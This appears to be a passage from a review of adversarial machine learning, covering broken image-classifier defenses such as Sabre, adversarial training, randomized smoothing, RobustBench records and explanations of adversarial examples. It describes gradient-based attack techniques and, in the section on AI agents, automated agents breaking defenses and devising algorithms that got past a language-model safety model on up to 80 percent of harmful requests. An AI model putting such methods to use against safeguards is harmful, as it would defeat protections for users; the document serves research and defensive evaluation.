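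The error-correcting codes defense combined many networks, each trained to give a yes-or-no answer about a different grouping of the classes. Its inventors checked for hidden gradients by plotting accuracy against the size of the permitted change to the image. Accuracy dropped steeply, which they took as "crucial evidence" that the defense was genuine. But it was still near 40 percent at a limit of 0.5, where an attacker can turn any picture solid gray. No classifier can do better than guessing on a gray square, which is 10 percent with ten classes, so their attack must have been failing to find errors.

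The cause was in the code, which squeezed each network's output into the range from 0 to 1 and later took logarithms. Rounding errors in this combination can destroy the gradient. When Tramèr and colleagues removed these steps and optimized a more stable score, accuracy dropped below 20 percent. Repeated attempts to produce each of the nine wrong labels lowered it below 5 percent.

Naming a mechanism did not make it easy to recognize. Athalye and colleagues had warned that the symptoms they listed might not cover every case, and someone still had to interpret the results. Many inventors also reused an attack that had beaten an earlier defense without adapting it to their own, and others used weak attacks instead. The k-winners-take-all defense was designed to destroy the gradient by letting only the strongest signals in each layer through, so that tiny changes to a picture made the scores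 jump. Its designers then tested it with attacks made on a separately trained copy, which they considered the strongest black-box attack. Tramèr and colleagues point out that such transferred attacks often succeed less than half the time, so they can rarely disprove a claim of 50 percent accuracy. Averaging the gradient over 20,000 random points near the picture was enough to break the defense.

### One line of code, four times

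The most extreme case is Sabre, a defense that filters noise out of a picture before classifying it. The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, one of the top computer security conferences, accepted it in 2024. The paper reported that attacks on CIFAR-10 succeeded only 11 percent of the time. Carlini (2024), in *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*, broke four successive versions of the code, each with a trivial edit.

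In the first version, the filter had a usable gradient, but the test code wrapped the filter in BPDA, a technique for recovering hidden gradients, which replaced that gradient with a poor estimate. Carlini removed the wrapper by changing one line. Accuracy on handwritten digits then fell below 5 percent, and to zero when the attack ran for 100 rounds instead of 7. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 also fell to zero.

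A revised version of Sabre added a rounding step that the paper had not described. It used a smooth approximation of rounding to keep the gradient usable, but a bug gave the approximation a negative slope almost everywhere, so the attack moved away from the errors. Carlini then inserted a BPDA wrapper, and the attack succeeded on every CIFAR-10 picture. It succeeded on only 21 percent of the digits, because rounding turned each pixel fully black or white, and a permitted change of 0.3 cannot turn black into white. That protection came from the rounding alone, and a 2017 defense that only rounded pixels had held attackers to a 13 percent success rate.

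The third version rounded without any smoothing and seemed to reach 90 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10. Carlini switched the rounding off while computing the attack and back on for the final test, which brought accuracy to zero. The fourth version had no rounding, and the standard attack raised the classifier's accuracy to 100 percent. Carlini reversed the attack's direction by putting a minus sign in front of its step size, which cut accuracy to 4 percent, below random guessing. He did not establish why the gradient pointed backward, and he reports that Sabre's authors declined to check the images he sent them.

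The original Sabre paper already contained signs of trouble. It reported almost 93 percent accuracy at a limit of 0.5, which is large enough to turn any picture into a gray square, and a speech classifier that scored 84 percent normally and 96 percent under attack. In a reply that Carlini printed in full, the Sabre team attributed the speech result to Sabre filtering more strongly when it meets more noise. On the accuracy at 0.5, they accepted the theory but said that a given attack might not find the pictures it predicts. That is true, and it is also why a failed attack is poor evidence of robustness. They had understood an "adaptive attack" to mean choosing the best of several existing attacks for each picture, and had left attacks designed specifically against Sabre to future work.

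### What reviewers accept and who checks

Carlini's 2020 essay gives three reasons why conferences keep accepting flawed defense papers. The first is that testing a defense properly is difficult, especially for people without a background in security. The second is a shortage of qualified reviewers. The third is the number of submissions, since each of the three big machine-learning conferences was receiving between fifty and a hundred defense papers at a time. If reviewers caught 95 percent of 80 flawed papers, four would still be accepted.

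Carlini's third reason is that inventors gain nothing from a thorough test. Somebody who spends six months on a defense and then breaks it has a negative result that no conference will accept. He does not accuse anyone of cheating, since good tests take time and people with deadlines spend their time on what reviewers demand. In his experience, reviewers wanted high accuracy against every kind of attacker and rejected sound papers that claimed protection only under a restricted threat model. He would have preferred researchers to do "something incremental, well". If he is right, reviewers were discouraging the modest, checkable results that could have served as intermediate milestones.

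According to *AutoAdvExBench*, researchers do not usually count breaking a single defense as a research contribution, so attackers collect eight, ten or thirteen and look for a common lesson. This encourages work on why defenses fail, but an ineffective defense can go unchallenged until someone assembles the next batch. Tramèr and colleagues skipped defenses that they expected to fail in the same way as one already on their list. Few people do this work, and Carlini is an author on all four papers that broke the defenses described here.

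Carlini and colleagues tried to teach more researchers how to test defenses with their 2019 guidelines, which include a checklist of common mistakes. Its items include confirming that many-step attacks beat one-step attacks and trying at least one attack that ignores gradients. They describe the checklist as "neither necessary nor sufficient". A worthless defense could pass every item, and adversarial training, among the strongest defenses known, did not pass them all.

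*AutoAttack*, a standard set of four attacks that needs no tuning, became popular partly in response to the checklist, according to *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026). But researchers can end up relying on a standard set instead of thinking about the specific defense. The Sabre paper used AutoAttack and described its defense as robust to adaptive attacks, although AutoAttack's creators regard it as a complement to such attacks. The paper also skipped several checklist items, five years after the checklist came out, and the reviewers allowed it. The attacks themselves are not always reliable either. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) found that many assessments still used unverified attack code and uneven amounts of computation, which can make a defense look better than it is.

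### What the breaks achieved

The clearest benefit of the 2018 attacks was that they removed false confidence. Otherwise, a company could have installed thermometer encoding, believing that it resisted 80 percent of attacks, and ended up less safe than with adversarial training alone. The breaks also gave the field better tests and showed that adversarial training deserved further work, since it survived when most of its rivals did not.

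Attempts to protect image classifiers did not produce a working defense. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) reviews these attempts and concludes that no existing defense combines practical robustness, mathematical guarantees and the ability to scale to large models. Adversarial training still holds up in tests, but it scales poorly and protects mainly against the kind of change used in training.

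The attackers don't deserve blame for this, because showing that a defense fails is a different job from building one that works. But researchers did learn less from each further break. The 2018 paper explained a class of failures. The 2020 paper taught researchers how to construct an attack, but Carlini wrote that there was no "new deep lesson" in how the thirteen defenses had failed. The Sabre paper mostly showed that reviewers had not absorbed the old lessons.

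### Letting AI agents break defenses

Breaking one more defense may be routine enough for a machine to do, and *AutoAdvExBench* tests whether AI agents can. Carlini, Rando and colleagues narrowed 612,495 research papers down to 211 that described clearly different defenses and came with code. Most of the code still would not run after a few hours of effort, usually because it depended on outdated software. This left 51 working implementations from 46 papers. They added 24 defenses from an online course, whose creators had rewritten them to be easy to analyze.

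An agent receives a defense's code and 1,000 pictures, and has to return altered pictures within the usual limits. It succeeds if the defense's accuracy falls below half its normal level. The agents worked through four steps, much as a human attacker would:

1. Get the defended classifier to run.
2. Make its gradient usable.
3. Try a single step along the gradient.
4. Extend this to an attack with many steps.

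In the first version of the study, from March 2025, the best agent on real defenses used Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It completed the first step for 31 of the 51 defenses, the second for 22, the third for 13 and the fourth for 11. Most failures came from messy code and happened before the agent began to attack. In the last two steps, the usual obstacle was a gradient that existed but gave no useful direction for the attack. When this happened in the final step, the agent never diagnosed the problem or worked out how to fix it, although Athalye and colleagues had published the diagnosis seven years earlier.

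Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) reported in the final version of their paper, from July, that Claude Opus 4 broke 30 percent of the real defenses and 79 percent of the course exercises. All their agents together broke 37 percent of the real defenses and 87 percent of the exercises. Tramèr and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the 2025 paper, had written five years earlier that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated".

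These scores are probably well below what AI can do now. In *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) describe a later Anthropic model, Claude Mythos Preview, as a "step-change" in the ability to turn software flaws into working attacks. Agents have also started to invent attack methods. In *Claudini* (2026), agents repeatedly proposed, tested and revised algorithms for attacking language models, and the resulting algorithms beat more than thirty published methods. Against one safety model, they succeeded on up to 80 percent of harmful requests the agents had not seen during development, compared with at most 50 percent for existing algorithms.

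In the March 2025 tests, an attempt to break a defense cost between $0.51 and $3.74. At that price, a single break has little value as a research result, especially in a field where nearly every defense that experts examine is broken. In cryptography, by contrast, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports an attack that significantly weakens a single digital signature scheme, HAWK, and describes the attack as a substantial research advance.

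Automated attacks become more useful for testing defenses before publication as they cost less to run. They would ease the shortage of reviewers and let inventors test a defense while they still have time to change its design. *Claudini* proposes making such attacks the minimum standard for evaluating any defense. But people may wrongly treat surviving an automated attack as proof that a defense works. In March 2025, for example, agents broke none of the 16 defenses written for an early version of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, because the agents kept calling functions that version does not have.

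## Small-perturbation robustness as an intermediate milestone

Most of the broken defenses for image classifiers were meant to keep the label correct when an attacker changed every color value in an image by a small amount. Adversarial training, which outlasted them, had the same goal. The usual limit on each change was 8 steps out of 255 for CIFAR-10 and 4 steps for ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories.

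Ian Goodfellow and two co-authors proposed small-perturbation robustness as a toy problem whose results would be easy to check. Gilmer and colleagues explain that a picture altered this slightly should still show the same thing, so it keeps its label. A program can then grade a model's answers on any number of altered pictures without a person looking at them.

The attacks were also automatic. In *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, Carlini contrasts classifiers with compiled programs, whose bugs people have to find one at a time. For a classifier, gradient descent searches for the attack, and Carlini said he could judge a new image defense in two days.

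Studying small changes also made logical sense, because an attacker who may make any change that leaves a cat looking like a cat may also make one that nobody notices. A classifier that fails against unnoticeable changes therefore cannot withstand this attacker. Rando and colleagues describe robustness to small changes as a necessary but not sufficient condition that let researchers compare methods quantitatively. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) called robustness against well-defined attackers "an important stepping stone".

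### Adversarial training

Mądry and colleagues wrote the goal as a single formula with two opposing parts:

min over θ of E[ max over δ in Δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ is the network's weights, E is the average over labeled pictures, and L is the loss, which is high when the network gives the correct label y a low probability. The attacker solves the inner problem, finding the permitted change δ that raises the loss most, and the trainer solves the outer problem, finding weights that keep this worst-case loss low.

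For CIFAR-10, one training step went as follows:

1. Take a small batch of labeled pictures and shift every color value by a random amount between −8 and 8.
2. Work out, for every color value, whether raising or lowering it would increase the loss, and move it 2 steps that way.
3. Pull back any value that is now more than 8 steps from the original.
4. Repeat the second and third operations until the attack has made seven moves.
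5. Adjust the weights slightly to lower the loss on the altered pictures, using the original labels.

Suppose a color value is originally 120, the attack randomly starts it at 123, and the loss keeps rising as the value increases. The attack moves it to 125, then 127, then 128, where it stays. The next time this picture comes up, the weights have changed and the attack starts from another random point.

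Adjusting the network's weights using the worst pictures is only useful if it lowers the worst-case loss. Danskin's theorem guarantees this for smooth functions when the attacker has found the true maximum. Neither condition holds for a real network, but the loss under attack still fell steadily in the experiments.

The attack used in training also had to be strong. When Mądry and colleagues trained with a one-step attack at this limit, the network learned to resist that attack but had no resistance to attacks with more steps. To check whether their own attack was missing more damaging perturbations, they ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of several pictures. The final losses were all similar, so they conjectured that no gradient-based attack would do much better.

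Their best CIFAR-10 network got 45.8 percent of pictures right under the strongest attack they tried. Years of better attacks have barely lowered that figure, and the version of the network on the public ranking RobustBench still scores 44.04 percent. The robustness claim has held up well, but the network failed on more than half of the pictures under attack. Without an attack, it got 87.3 percent right, compared with 95.2 percent for the same design after ordinary training. Small networks did worse, and some gave every picture the same label.

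### Certificates from random noise

Surviving attacks does not prove that a classifier is robust, and proofs for large networks were out of reach until researchers tried to prove robustness for a modified classifier instead of the original. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) builds a new classifier g from any classifier f. To label a picture x, g adds random noise to many copies of x, runs f on each and returns the most common answer. Each color value gets its own noise, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ.

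Let p_A be the probability that f gives a noisy copy the most common label, and p_B the probability of the runner-up. Then g gives the same answer for every change with ‖δ‖₂ smaller than

R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

where Φ⁻¹ again converts a probability into a point on the standard bell curve. Take σ = 0.5, on a scale where color values run from 0 to 1, and suppose f labels 90 percent of the noisy copies "cat" and 10 percent "dog". Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) about −1.28, so R is 0.25 × 2.56, or 0.64.

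The proof works because moving the picture by δ moves the whole cloud of noisy copies with it, and the old and new clouds overlap. Among all classifiers that label 90 percent of the old cloud "cat", the one that loses most from the move has a flat boundary at right angles to δ. Its share of "cat" answers drops to

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖₂/σ)

With the same numbers, a change of length 0.3 leaves 75 percent and a change of length 0.64 leaves 50 percent, at which point "dog" can win. No other classifier can do worse, so the guarantee holds for any f. A stronger guarantee would require knowing more than p_A and p_B.

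Nobody can compute these probabilities exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate them from samples. As a result, each certificate has a small, adjustable chance of being wrong, and labeling one picture with g takes many runs of the network.

More noise allows a larger radius but hides more of the picture. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues certified 49 percent of pictures at a radius of 0.5, with a classifier that was 67 percent accurate without an attack. At a radius of 3, they certified 12 percent, and accuracy without an attack fell to 44 percent. At the time, no other method could certify full-size ImageNet pictures.

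These certificates limit the total length of the change, so they don't solve the standard problem, which limits the change to each color value. An attacker who moves all 3,072 color values of a CIFAR-10 picture by 8 steps makes a change of length 1.74, far outside a radius of 0.64. Proofs exist for the 8-step limit too, but networks trained to allow them have lost a lot of accuracy. One network on RobustBench is provably robust on 32.24 percent of the test pictures and classifies 32.64 percent correctly under attack, so its true robust accuracy is known almost exactly. It classifies only 44.73 percent of unaltered pictures correctly.

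### AutoAttack and RobustBench

For networks without proofs, robustness comparisons were only as reliable as the attacks used, and each group chose its own. Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein introduced AutoAttack, a set of four attacks intended to replace these choices, in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020). Two are versions of the attack used in adversarial training, modified to set the step size automatically. A third searches for the smallest change that alters the label. The fourth, Square Attack, tries random changes without using gradients, so a defense cannot stop it by hiding gradients.

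A picture counts as correct only if it survives all four attacks. This matters because attacks with similar success rates can succeed on different pictures. If two attacks each succeed on 40 out of 100 pictures, but share only 30 of them, together they succeed on 50.

RobustBench tests defended classifiers with AutoAttack, a set of four attacks. To discourage defenses that work only against those four, Croce and colleagues also invite outsiders to submit adaptive attacks, and they rank each classifier by the lowest accuracy anyone has found. *MeanSparse* (2024) illustrates why adaptive attacks are needed. Its method suppresses small variations in the internal signals of an adversarially trained network, and it seemed to raise the top-ranked network's robust accuracy from 73.71 to 75.28 percent. An adaptive attack using BPDA, a technique for getting around obstructed gradients, lowered that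 figure to 73.10 percent, which eliminated the improvement. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) still gives 75.28 percent as the record.

### From 44 to 74 percent

The table gives the best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at the 8-step limit for each year with a new record, according to RobustBench as of April 2026.

| Year | Robust accuracy | Ordinary accuracy | Main addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 44.04% | 87.14% | Adversarial training with a many-step attack |
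| 2019 | 59.53% | 89.69% | Extra photographs without labels |
| 2020 | 65.87% | 91.10% | Larger networks, with extra photographs |
| 2021 | 66.56% | 92.23% | Better ways of varying the training pictures |
| 2023 | 71.07% | 93.27% | 50 million computer-generated pictures |
| 2024 | 73.71% | 93.68% | 300 million computer-generated pictures |

The ranking had no entries from 2025 or 2026, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (June 2026) still listed the 2024 network first.

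Carlini said in a 2024 talk that record robust accuracy had risen in a nearly straight line until 2020, and that the trend would have reached about 90 percent by then. Instead, he said, progress "plateaued" after some nine thousand papers. "Plateaued" is a little strong for the years up to 2024. Robust accuracy rose by 22 points from 2018 to 2020 and by another 8 points over the next four years, while ordinary accuracy also improved. But every entry in the table uses adversarial training, and most of the later gains came from more data and larger networks. The lack of newer entries is harder to interpret, since many researchers had moved on to language models by then.

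Harder data sets are further behind. With 100 categories instead of 10, the best network on RobustBench keeps 42.66 percent accuracy.

Bartoldson and colleagues, who hold the 2024 record, asked whether more computation would finish the job. They trained networks of eight sizes on up to 100 million generated pictures of varying quality and fitted a curve to the results. For pictures of perfect quality it has the form

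L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

where N is the number of weights, D the number of training pictures, and the other letters are constants. A larger network shrinks the first term and more pictures shrink the second, but E remains however much anyone spends. It corresponds to a robust accuracy of about 90 percent.

The fit suggested that earlier record holders had trained networks that were too large on too few pictures. With the computing budget of a previous record, Bartoldson and colleagues trained a network less than a third the size and scored about a point higher. Their prediction of about 90 percent at the far end of the curve is less reliable, because it extends roughly a billionfold beyond the computation used for their best network. It does match their estimate for people.

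Carlini suspects that small-perturbation robustness was too hard a problem, because the attacker knows everything about the network and can change every pixel. If so, it was a poor choice of intermediate milestone.

### Attackers who ignore the limit

Gilmer and colleagues had a different complaint in 2018, which was that the threats cited to motivate research on small perturbations often didn't require them. They found well over fifty papers that studied small changes to a randomly chosen picture, many of them citing security as the reason, and examined the threats those papers mentioned. The most common was a subtly altered stop sign that a self-driving car would misread. An attacker could more easily knock the sign over, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works every time. The wind also knocks over stop signs, so the car has to cope with missing ones anyway. A driver who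 wants to avoid speeding tickets can buy a spray that overexposes photographs of the license plate. A person trying to pass a guarded checkpoint needs a disguise that fools the guard as well as the camera.

Attackers differ in what they must preserve. A pirate streaming a boxing match has to keep it watchable. A spammer has to deliver an advertisement but can write the message from scratch, and someone unlocking a stolen phone can show it anything. None of them has to keep every color value within 8 steps of an original image. This limit also poorly matches what people notice, because shifting a photograph sideways by one pixel is almost invisible but changes many color values by far more than 8.

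In their simplest attack, the attacker submits unaltered pictures until the classifier gets one wrong. Adversarial training makes this easier because it lowers accuracy on ordinary pictures. By RobustBench's figures, the 2018 network misclassifies about one ordinary picture in 8, and an undefended network about one in 19. This loss of accuracy has shrunk since then but has not disappeared. Bunzel calculates that the ten most robust CIFAR-10 networks average 93.65 percent accuracy on ordinary pictures, while the best undefended network reaches 99.5 percent. The defended networks therefore make about 13 times as many mistakes on these pictures. Part of that gap comes from comparing different network designs, but the average loss was still about 8 percentage points for 41 defended networks that he could match with an undefended one of the same design.

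Goodfellow, although a co-author, disagreed with this part of the paper. He argued that the number of errors matters less for security than how easily an attacker can find them, repeat them and use them against other models. He proposed choosing a classifier by estimating how often an attacker will be present. If a share q of all inputs comes from an attacker, a defended network does better overall when

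ordinary accuracy lost × (1 − q) < robust accuracy gained × q

The undefended network on RobustBench classifies 94.78 percent of ordinary pictures correctly and none under attack. The 2018 network is 7.64 points less accurate on ordinary pictures but 44.04 points more accurate under attack, so it is the better choice if more than about 15 percent of inputs are attacks. For the 2024 network, the threshold is about 1.5 percent. If the 2024 network were instead compared with an undefended network that had 99.5 percent ordinary accuracy, the threshold would be about 7 percent, assuming the undefended network fails completely under attack.

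The milestone led to progress by this measure, but q covers only attackers who stay within the limit, so it leaves out the pirate and the spammer.

### Whether the condition is necessary

The usual reply is that small-perturbation robustness is necessary, though nobody expected it to be sufficient, so researchers may as well solve the part they can measure. This argument assumes that small changes never alter what a picture shows.

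Bartoldson and colleagues tested that claim on the 2,629 attacked pictures that their best network got wrong. Three members of the research team and GPT-4 labeled each one. The researchers counted a picture as valid if at least two of the four gave the original label, or if one person gave it with high confidence. By this rule, 727 pictures, more than a quarter, no longer fit their labels. In 39 percent of those, the network and most of the people gave the same wrong answer, because the attack had made the picture look like another object.

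Perfect robust accuracy at 8 steps is therefore not necessary for anything worth having. Excluding the invalid pictures raises the network's score from 73.71 to 79.49 percent and the estimate for people from about 90 to about 96 percent. The panel was very small and most of its members had a stake in the result, but the finding holds as long as some pictures really did change.

A more careful version of the condition still holds. A robust classifier must keep its answer under every small change after which people still see the original object. This version is harder to measure because people have to look at the changed pictures, and they have to do so again for each new network, since the attack produces different pictures for each one. Gilmer and colleagues pointed out that the best automatic measures of whether two pictures show the same thing are themselves neural networks, which an attacker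 can also fool.

The condition also applies only to classifiers, not to the systems that contain them. A phone can check the depth and heat of a face as well as its image, and a voice assistant can announce every command it receives. Such a system may be secure enough even if its classifier fails the 8-step test.

Small-perturbation robustness can still be a useful milestone. It is necessary for general robustness, so testing for it can rule out bad defenses, and has ruled out dozens. But resisting small perturbations three-quarters of the time doesn't necessarily mean a classifier is three-quarters of the way to general robustness. That depends on whether the methods that raise the score also improve robustness to other kinds of input.

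### What carried over to other problems

The early evidence was discouraging. Mądry and colleagues had trained a network on handwritten digits that kept 89 percent accuracy when an attacker could change each pixel by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. Many people tried and failed to break it within that limit. Gilmer and colleagues ignored the limit and changed only background pixels more than two pixels from any bright stroke. A person could still read the digits easily, but the network's accuracy fell to zero. They also drew a single line across each picture at a random angle, without using the network's weights, and typically needed six tries to cause a mistake.

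The same network had seemed to resist changes measured by ‖δ‖₂, though it had not been trained on them. Gilmer and colleagues report that attackers later fooled it with changes that were small by other measures. They concluded that the best methods essentially optimized the chosen score and did not generalize. They also expect that inverting a picture's brightness would fool a classifier that has not been trained on inverted pictures. A printed patch that covers part of a scene also falls outside the training limit, because it changes a few pixels completely.

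Adversarial training has had mixed results against image corruptions caused by weather and cameras. Ford and colleagues found that adversarially trained networks coped better with random noise but worse with fog and low contrast. RobustBench ranks models' robustness to these common corruptions separately from their robustness to adversarial perturbations.

The clearest benefit concerned what networks respond to. Attacks on ordinary networks usually add what looks like faint static, while attacks on adversarially trained networks tend to add recognizable parts of another object. This is how the attacks misled people in the study by Bartoldson and colleagues. Bartoldson and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment in which altered pictures fooled people more easily when the attacked network had first been made robust. This suggests that robust networks rely more on features that people also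 use. Tsipras and colleagues had reported something similar in 2018. The pixels that most affected the answer traced the edges of objects in their robust networks but looked random in ordinary ones.

That result is about how models work rather than about security, which fits Gilmer and colleagues' 2018 suggestion to present work on small changes as basic machine-learning research. For security, they preferred a different milestone, in which researchers train a classifier on some families of harmless alterations and test it on unseen families. This test doesn't require a search for the worst case, so it avoids the repeated cycle of claims and refutations. For the same reason, passing it would be little evidence that a classifier could withstand a determined attacker.

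### A contest without a limit

Some researchers tried to replace the milestone with something closer to the real goal. In *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (2018), Tom Brown and colleagues, including Goodfellow and Carlini, announced a public contest to build a classifier that told birds from bicycles. The classifier could decline to answer on difficult pictures, but it was never allowed to be confidently wrong. Attackers could submit any picture that people agreed clearly showed a bird or a bicycle. A warm-up round with a fixed set of attacks came first.

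After the contest, the field still studied mostly small changes. *Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet Competition* (Chen, Mao and colleagues, 2021) described a separate competition for attackers, but in 2025 Rando and colleagues wrote that unrestricted attacks had received some study while the vast majority of research had stayed with the narrow problem. The first contest's rules may be part of the reason, because they gave up what had made the narrow problem attractive. People had to judge the attackers' pictures, and a defense lost if it made a single confident mistake, even if it was much better than the one before.

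## Image attacks that transfer and image attacks that people can describe

Adversarial training made classifiers more robust without explaining why small changes fool them. Two properties of attacks seemed to offer clues. If an attack transfers between models, that suggests the models share a weakness, and if people can describe the attack, they may be able to tell what the weakness is. Some attacks have both properties, like the cyclic attack on Go programs, but others have only one. Faint static computed to fool one network often fools others, although nobody can say what it exploits. An attack that people can describe may work only on the network it was found on.

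### Predictive patterns that people cannot see

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, traced transfer to the training data. Training rewards a classifier only for accuracy, so the classifier will use any pattern that predicts the label, including patterns that mean nothing to people. Ilyas and colleagues call such a pattern a feature. They treat it as a function f that turns a picture x into a number, scaled to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. With two classes, labeled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if

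E[y · f(x)] > 0

where E is again the average over labeled pictures. It is robustly useful if it still points toward the right label after an attacker has made the worst permitted change δ:

E[min over δ in Δ of y · f(x + δ)] > 0

A non-robust feature is useful on ordinary pictures but not under attack.

In the artificial data from the proof by Tsipras and colleagues, the feature x₁ is robustly useful because an attacker who shifts every feature by 0.06 lowers the average of y · x₁ only from 0.90 to 0.84. The many weak features are non-robust because the same shift lowers their average from 0.03 to −0.03.

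If real pictures contain non-robust features, two models trained on similar pictures will probably both learn them, and an attack on those features will fool both models. To find out whether such features exist, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set in which nearly every label looks wrong:

1. Train an ordinary classifier on CIFAR-10.
2. Give every training picture a new class, either at random or by a fixed rule, such as deer to dog and dog to frog.
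3. Change the picture slightly until the classifier assigns it to the new class.
4. Label the changed picture with the new class.
5. Train a second classifier from scratch on these pictures and labels.
6. Test it on ordinary, unaltered pictures with their correct labels.

Under the fixed rule, a person who learned from this set would call every dog a frog and get every test picture wrong. The second classifier got 43.7 percent right, compared with 10 percent for guessing. The table gives Ilyas and colleagues' results for CIFAR-10 and a restricted version of ImageNet.

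| Training set | Accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures | Accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Original pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Changed pictures, new class chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Changed pictures, new class chosen by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

In the fixed-rule set, the pictures labeled "dog" showed deer, and only the small changes had anything to do with dogs. The second classifier still learned to recognize real dogs, which it could not have done if the changes had exploited only an accident of the first network.

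A companion experiment removed non-robust features instead. Ilyas and colleagues took an adversarially trained network and a picture from the training set. They altered an unrelated picture until the network's last internal layer responded to it as it had to the first one. The altered picture kept the features that the robust network used and as few others as possible. An ordinary classifier trained on such pictures was much more robust than usual, even though its training included no attacks. When they repeated the procedure with an ordinary network in place of the robust one, the new classifier was accurate but had almost no robustness.

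The evidence on transfer itself is thinner. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the fixed-rule set, which they had made by attacking a sixth network. The designs that learned most from the set were also fooled most often by attacks on the sixth network. This is the pattern to expect if networks share features, but only five designs were tested.

### Attacks that carry no useful features

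The online journal *Distill* published several comments on this work in 2019. One comment, *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, suggested that the second classifier might have copied the first. Ilyas and colleagues replied that the experiment also works when the two classifiers have different designs, so the second could only be copying features, as they had claimed, and not the first one's weights.

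Another worry was that the small changes might contain faint traces of robust features. When the new classes are random, a robust feature starts out unrelated to the new labels, so even a slight push toward "dog" gives the second classifier something to learn. In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) trained a linear classifier that could use only ten provably robust features. After training on the randomly relabeled set, it classified 23.5 percent of ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures correctly. Robust features therefore explain a good part of the 63.3 percent in the table, and a more complex classifier might have found more of them. On the fixed-rule set, the same method scored 6.81 percent, worse than guessing, because robust features there point to the wrong class. This makes the 43.7 percent better evidence for non-robust features than the 63.3 percent.

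Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that some attacks use no such features. To attack a network f, Nakkiran trained ten more networks f₁ to f₁₀ with the same design and moved the picture in the direction

−(∇L(f, x, target label) + average of ∇L(fᵢ, x, correct label))

where L is again the loss. Each step pushes f toward the wrong label and keeps the other ten on the right one. With the usual limit of 8 steps per color value, these attacks fooled f 98.6 percent of the time, almost as often as ordinary attacks. But they produced the intended wrong label in a newly trained network only 0.8 percent of the time, compared with 52.1 percent for ordinary attacks.

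Nakkiran then repeated the fixed-rule experiment with the new attacks. The second classifier got only 2.5 percent of ordinary pictures right and gave 76 percent of them the label the rule assigned, so it had learned from what a person would see. With ordinary attacks, it got 23.7 percent right and followed the rule on 40.4 percent, so it still learned more from the visible content of the pictures than from the hidden changes. When Nakkiran limited the total length of the change instead, it learned more from the hidden changes.

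Adversarial examples can also arise when the data contain no non-robust features by any reasonable definition. Nakkiran's example is a set of all-black and all-white images with slight pixel noise, in which 10 percent of the labels are wrong. Pixel values range from −1 to 1, and a simple classifier can withstand a change of 0.9 to every pixel. Nakkiran trained a large network on 10,000 of these images until it had memorized the wrong labels. A change of 0.01 then changed its classification of almost every test image. The network was robust when training stopped after one pass through the data.

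Ilyas and colleagues replied that they had never meant to attribute every adversarial example to features, and that they had noted this in a footnote to their paper. They also pointed out that the attacks without useful features were the ones that did not transfer, as their account predicts. This is a fair point, and Nakkiran had to add an extra term to the attack to produce such examples. Ordinary attacks on these networks evidently exploit useful patterns, at least partly. Researchers still dispute how useful these patterns are, and *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether they should be called features.

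None of these experiments shows what the patterns are. Researchers infer a non-robust feature from how networks respond to it, but they cannot name it as they could name /Linearized in the PDF detector. The same is true of the nonsense suffixes that transfer between language models. Ilyas and colleagues concluded that as long as a model relies on non-robust features, no explanation of it can be both meaningful to people and faithful to the model.

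### Too many features in too little space

A rival explanation is that the fault lies in how a network stores features. If one layer of a network represents a picture with 20 numbers, at most 20 directions can be at right angles to one another. To represent 100 features, the layer has to use overlapping directions, which researchers call superposition. The overlap usually does little harm, since most features are absent from most pictures.

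Let aᵢ be the strength of feature i in a picture and vᵢ its direction, with length 1. When a later layer reads off feature j, it gets

aⱼ + Σ aᵢ (vᵢ · vⱼ), summed over every other feature i

The sum is interference from the other features. If 100 features share 20 dimensions evenly, the typical overlap vᵢ · vⱼ is about 0.2 in size. Two other features at full strength then shift the reading by about 0.4 at most, and the network can learn to ignore shifts of that size. But an attacker can change all 99 other features by 0.05, each in whichever direction raises the reading. This adds 99 × 0.05 × 0.2, or about 1, which is as much as feature j would add at full strength. The whole change has a length of only 0.5, and a change of that length to feature j alone would raise the reading by only 0.5.

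Researchers can test this idea in very small networks, where they decide what the features are. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes a 2022 experiment in which vulnerability to attack more than tripled as superposition formed. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) extended this work with networks trained to compress 100 features into 20 dimensions and then reconstruct them. Such networks represent more features when each feature occurs less often in the data. Across 30 networks trained at different levels of rarity, vulnerability rose with the number of features represented per dimension, apart from one dip. Adversarial training lowered that number.

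Gorton and Lewis think superposition may be the primary cause of adversarial examples. There are several reasons for doubt:

- Rarer features also mean different data, and a network that stores more features gives an attacker more of them to manipulate. The correlation alone does not prove that overlap is responsible. Gorton and Lewis argue that the change in data should, if anything, have made attacks harder.
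- Their measure of superposition is the sum of the squared weights divided by the number of dimensions. It makes sense in their networks, which use the same weights to squeeze and to reconstruct. In many ordinary classifiers, doubling the weights in a layer would quadruple the measure without changing a single label.
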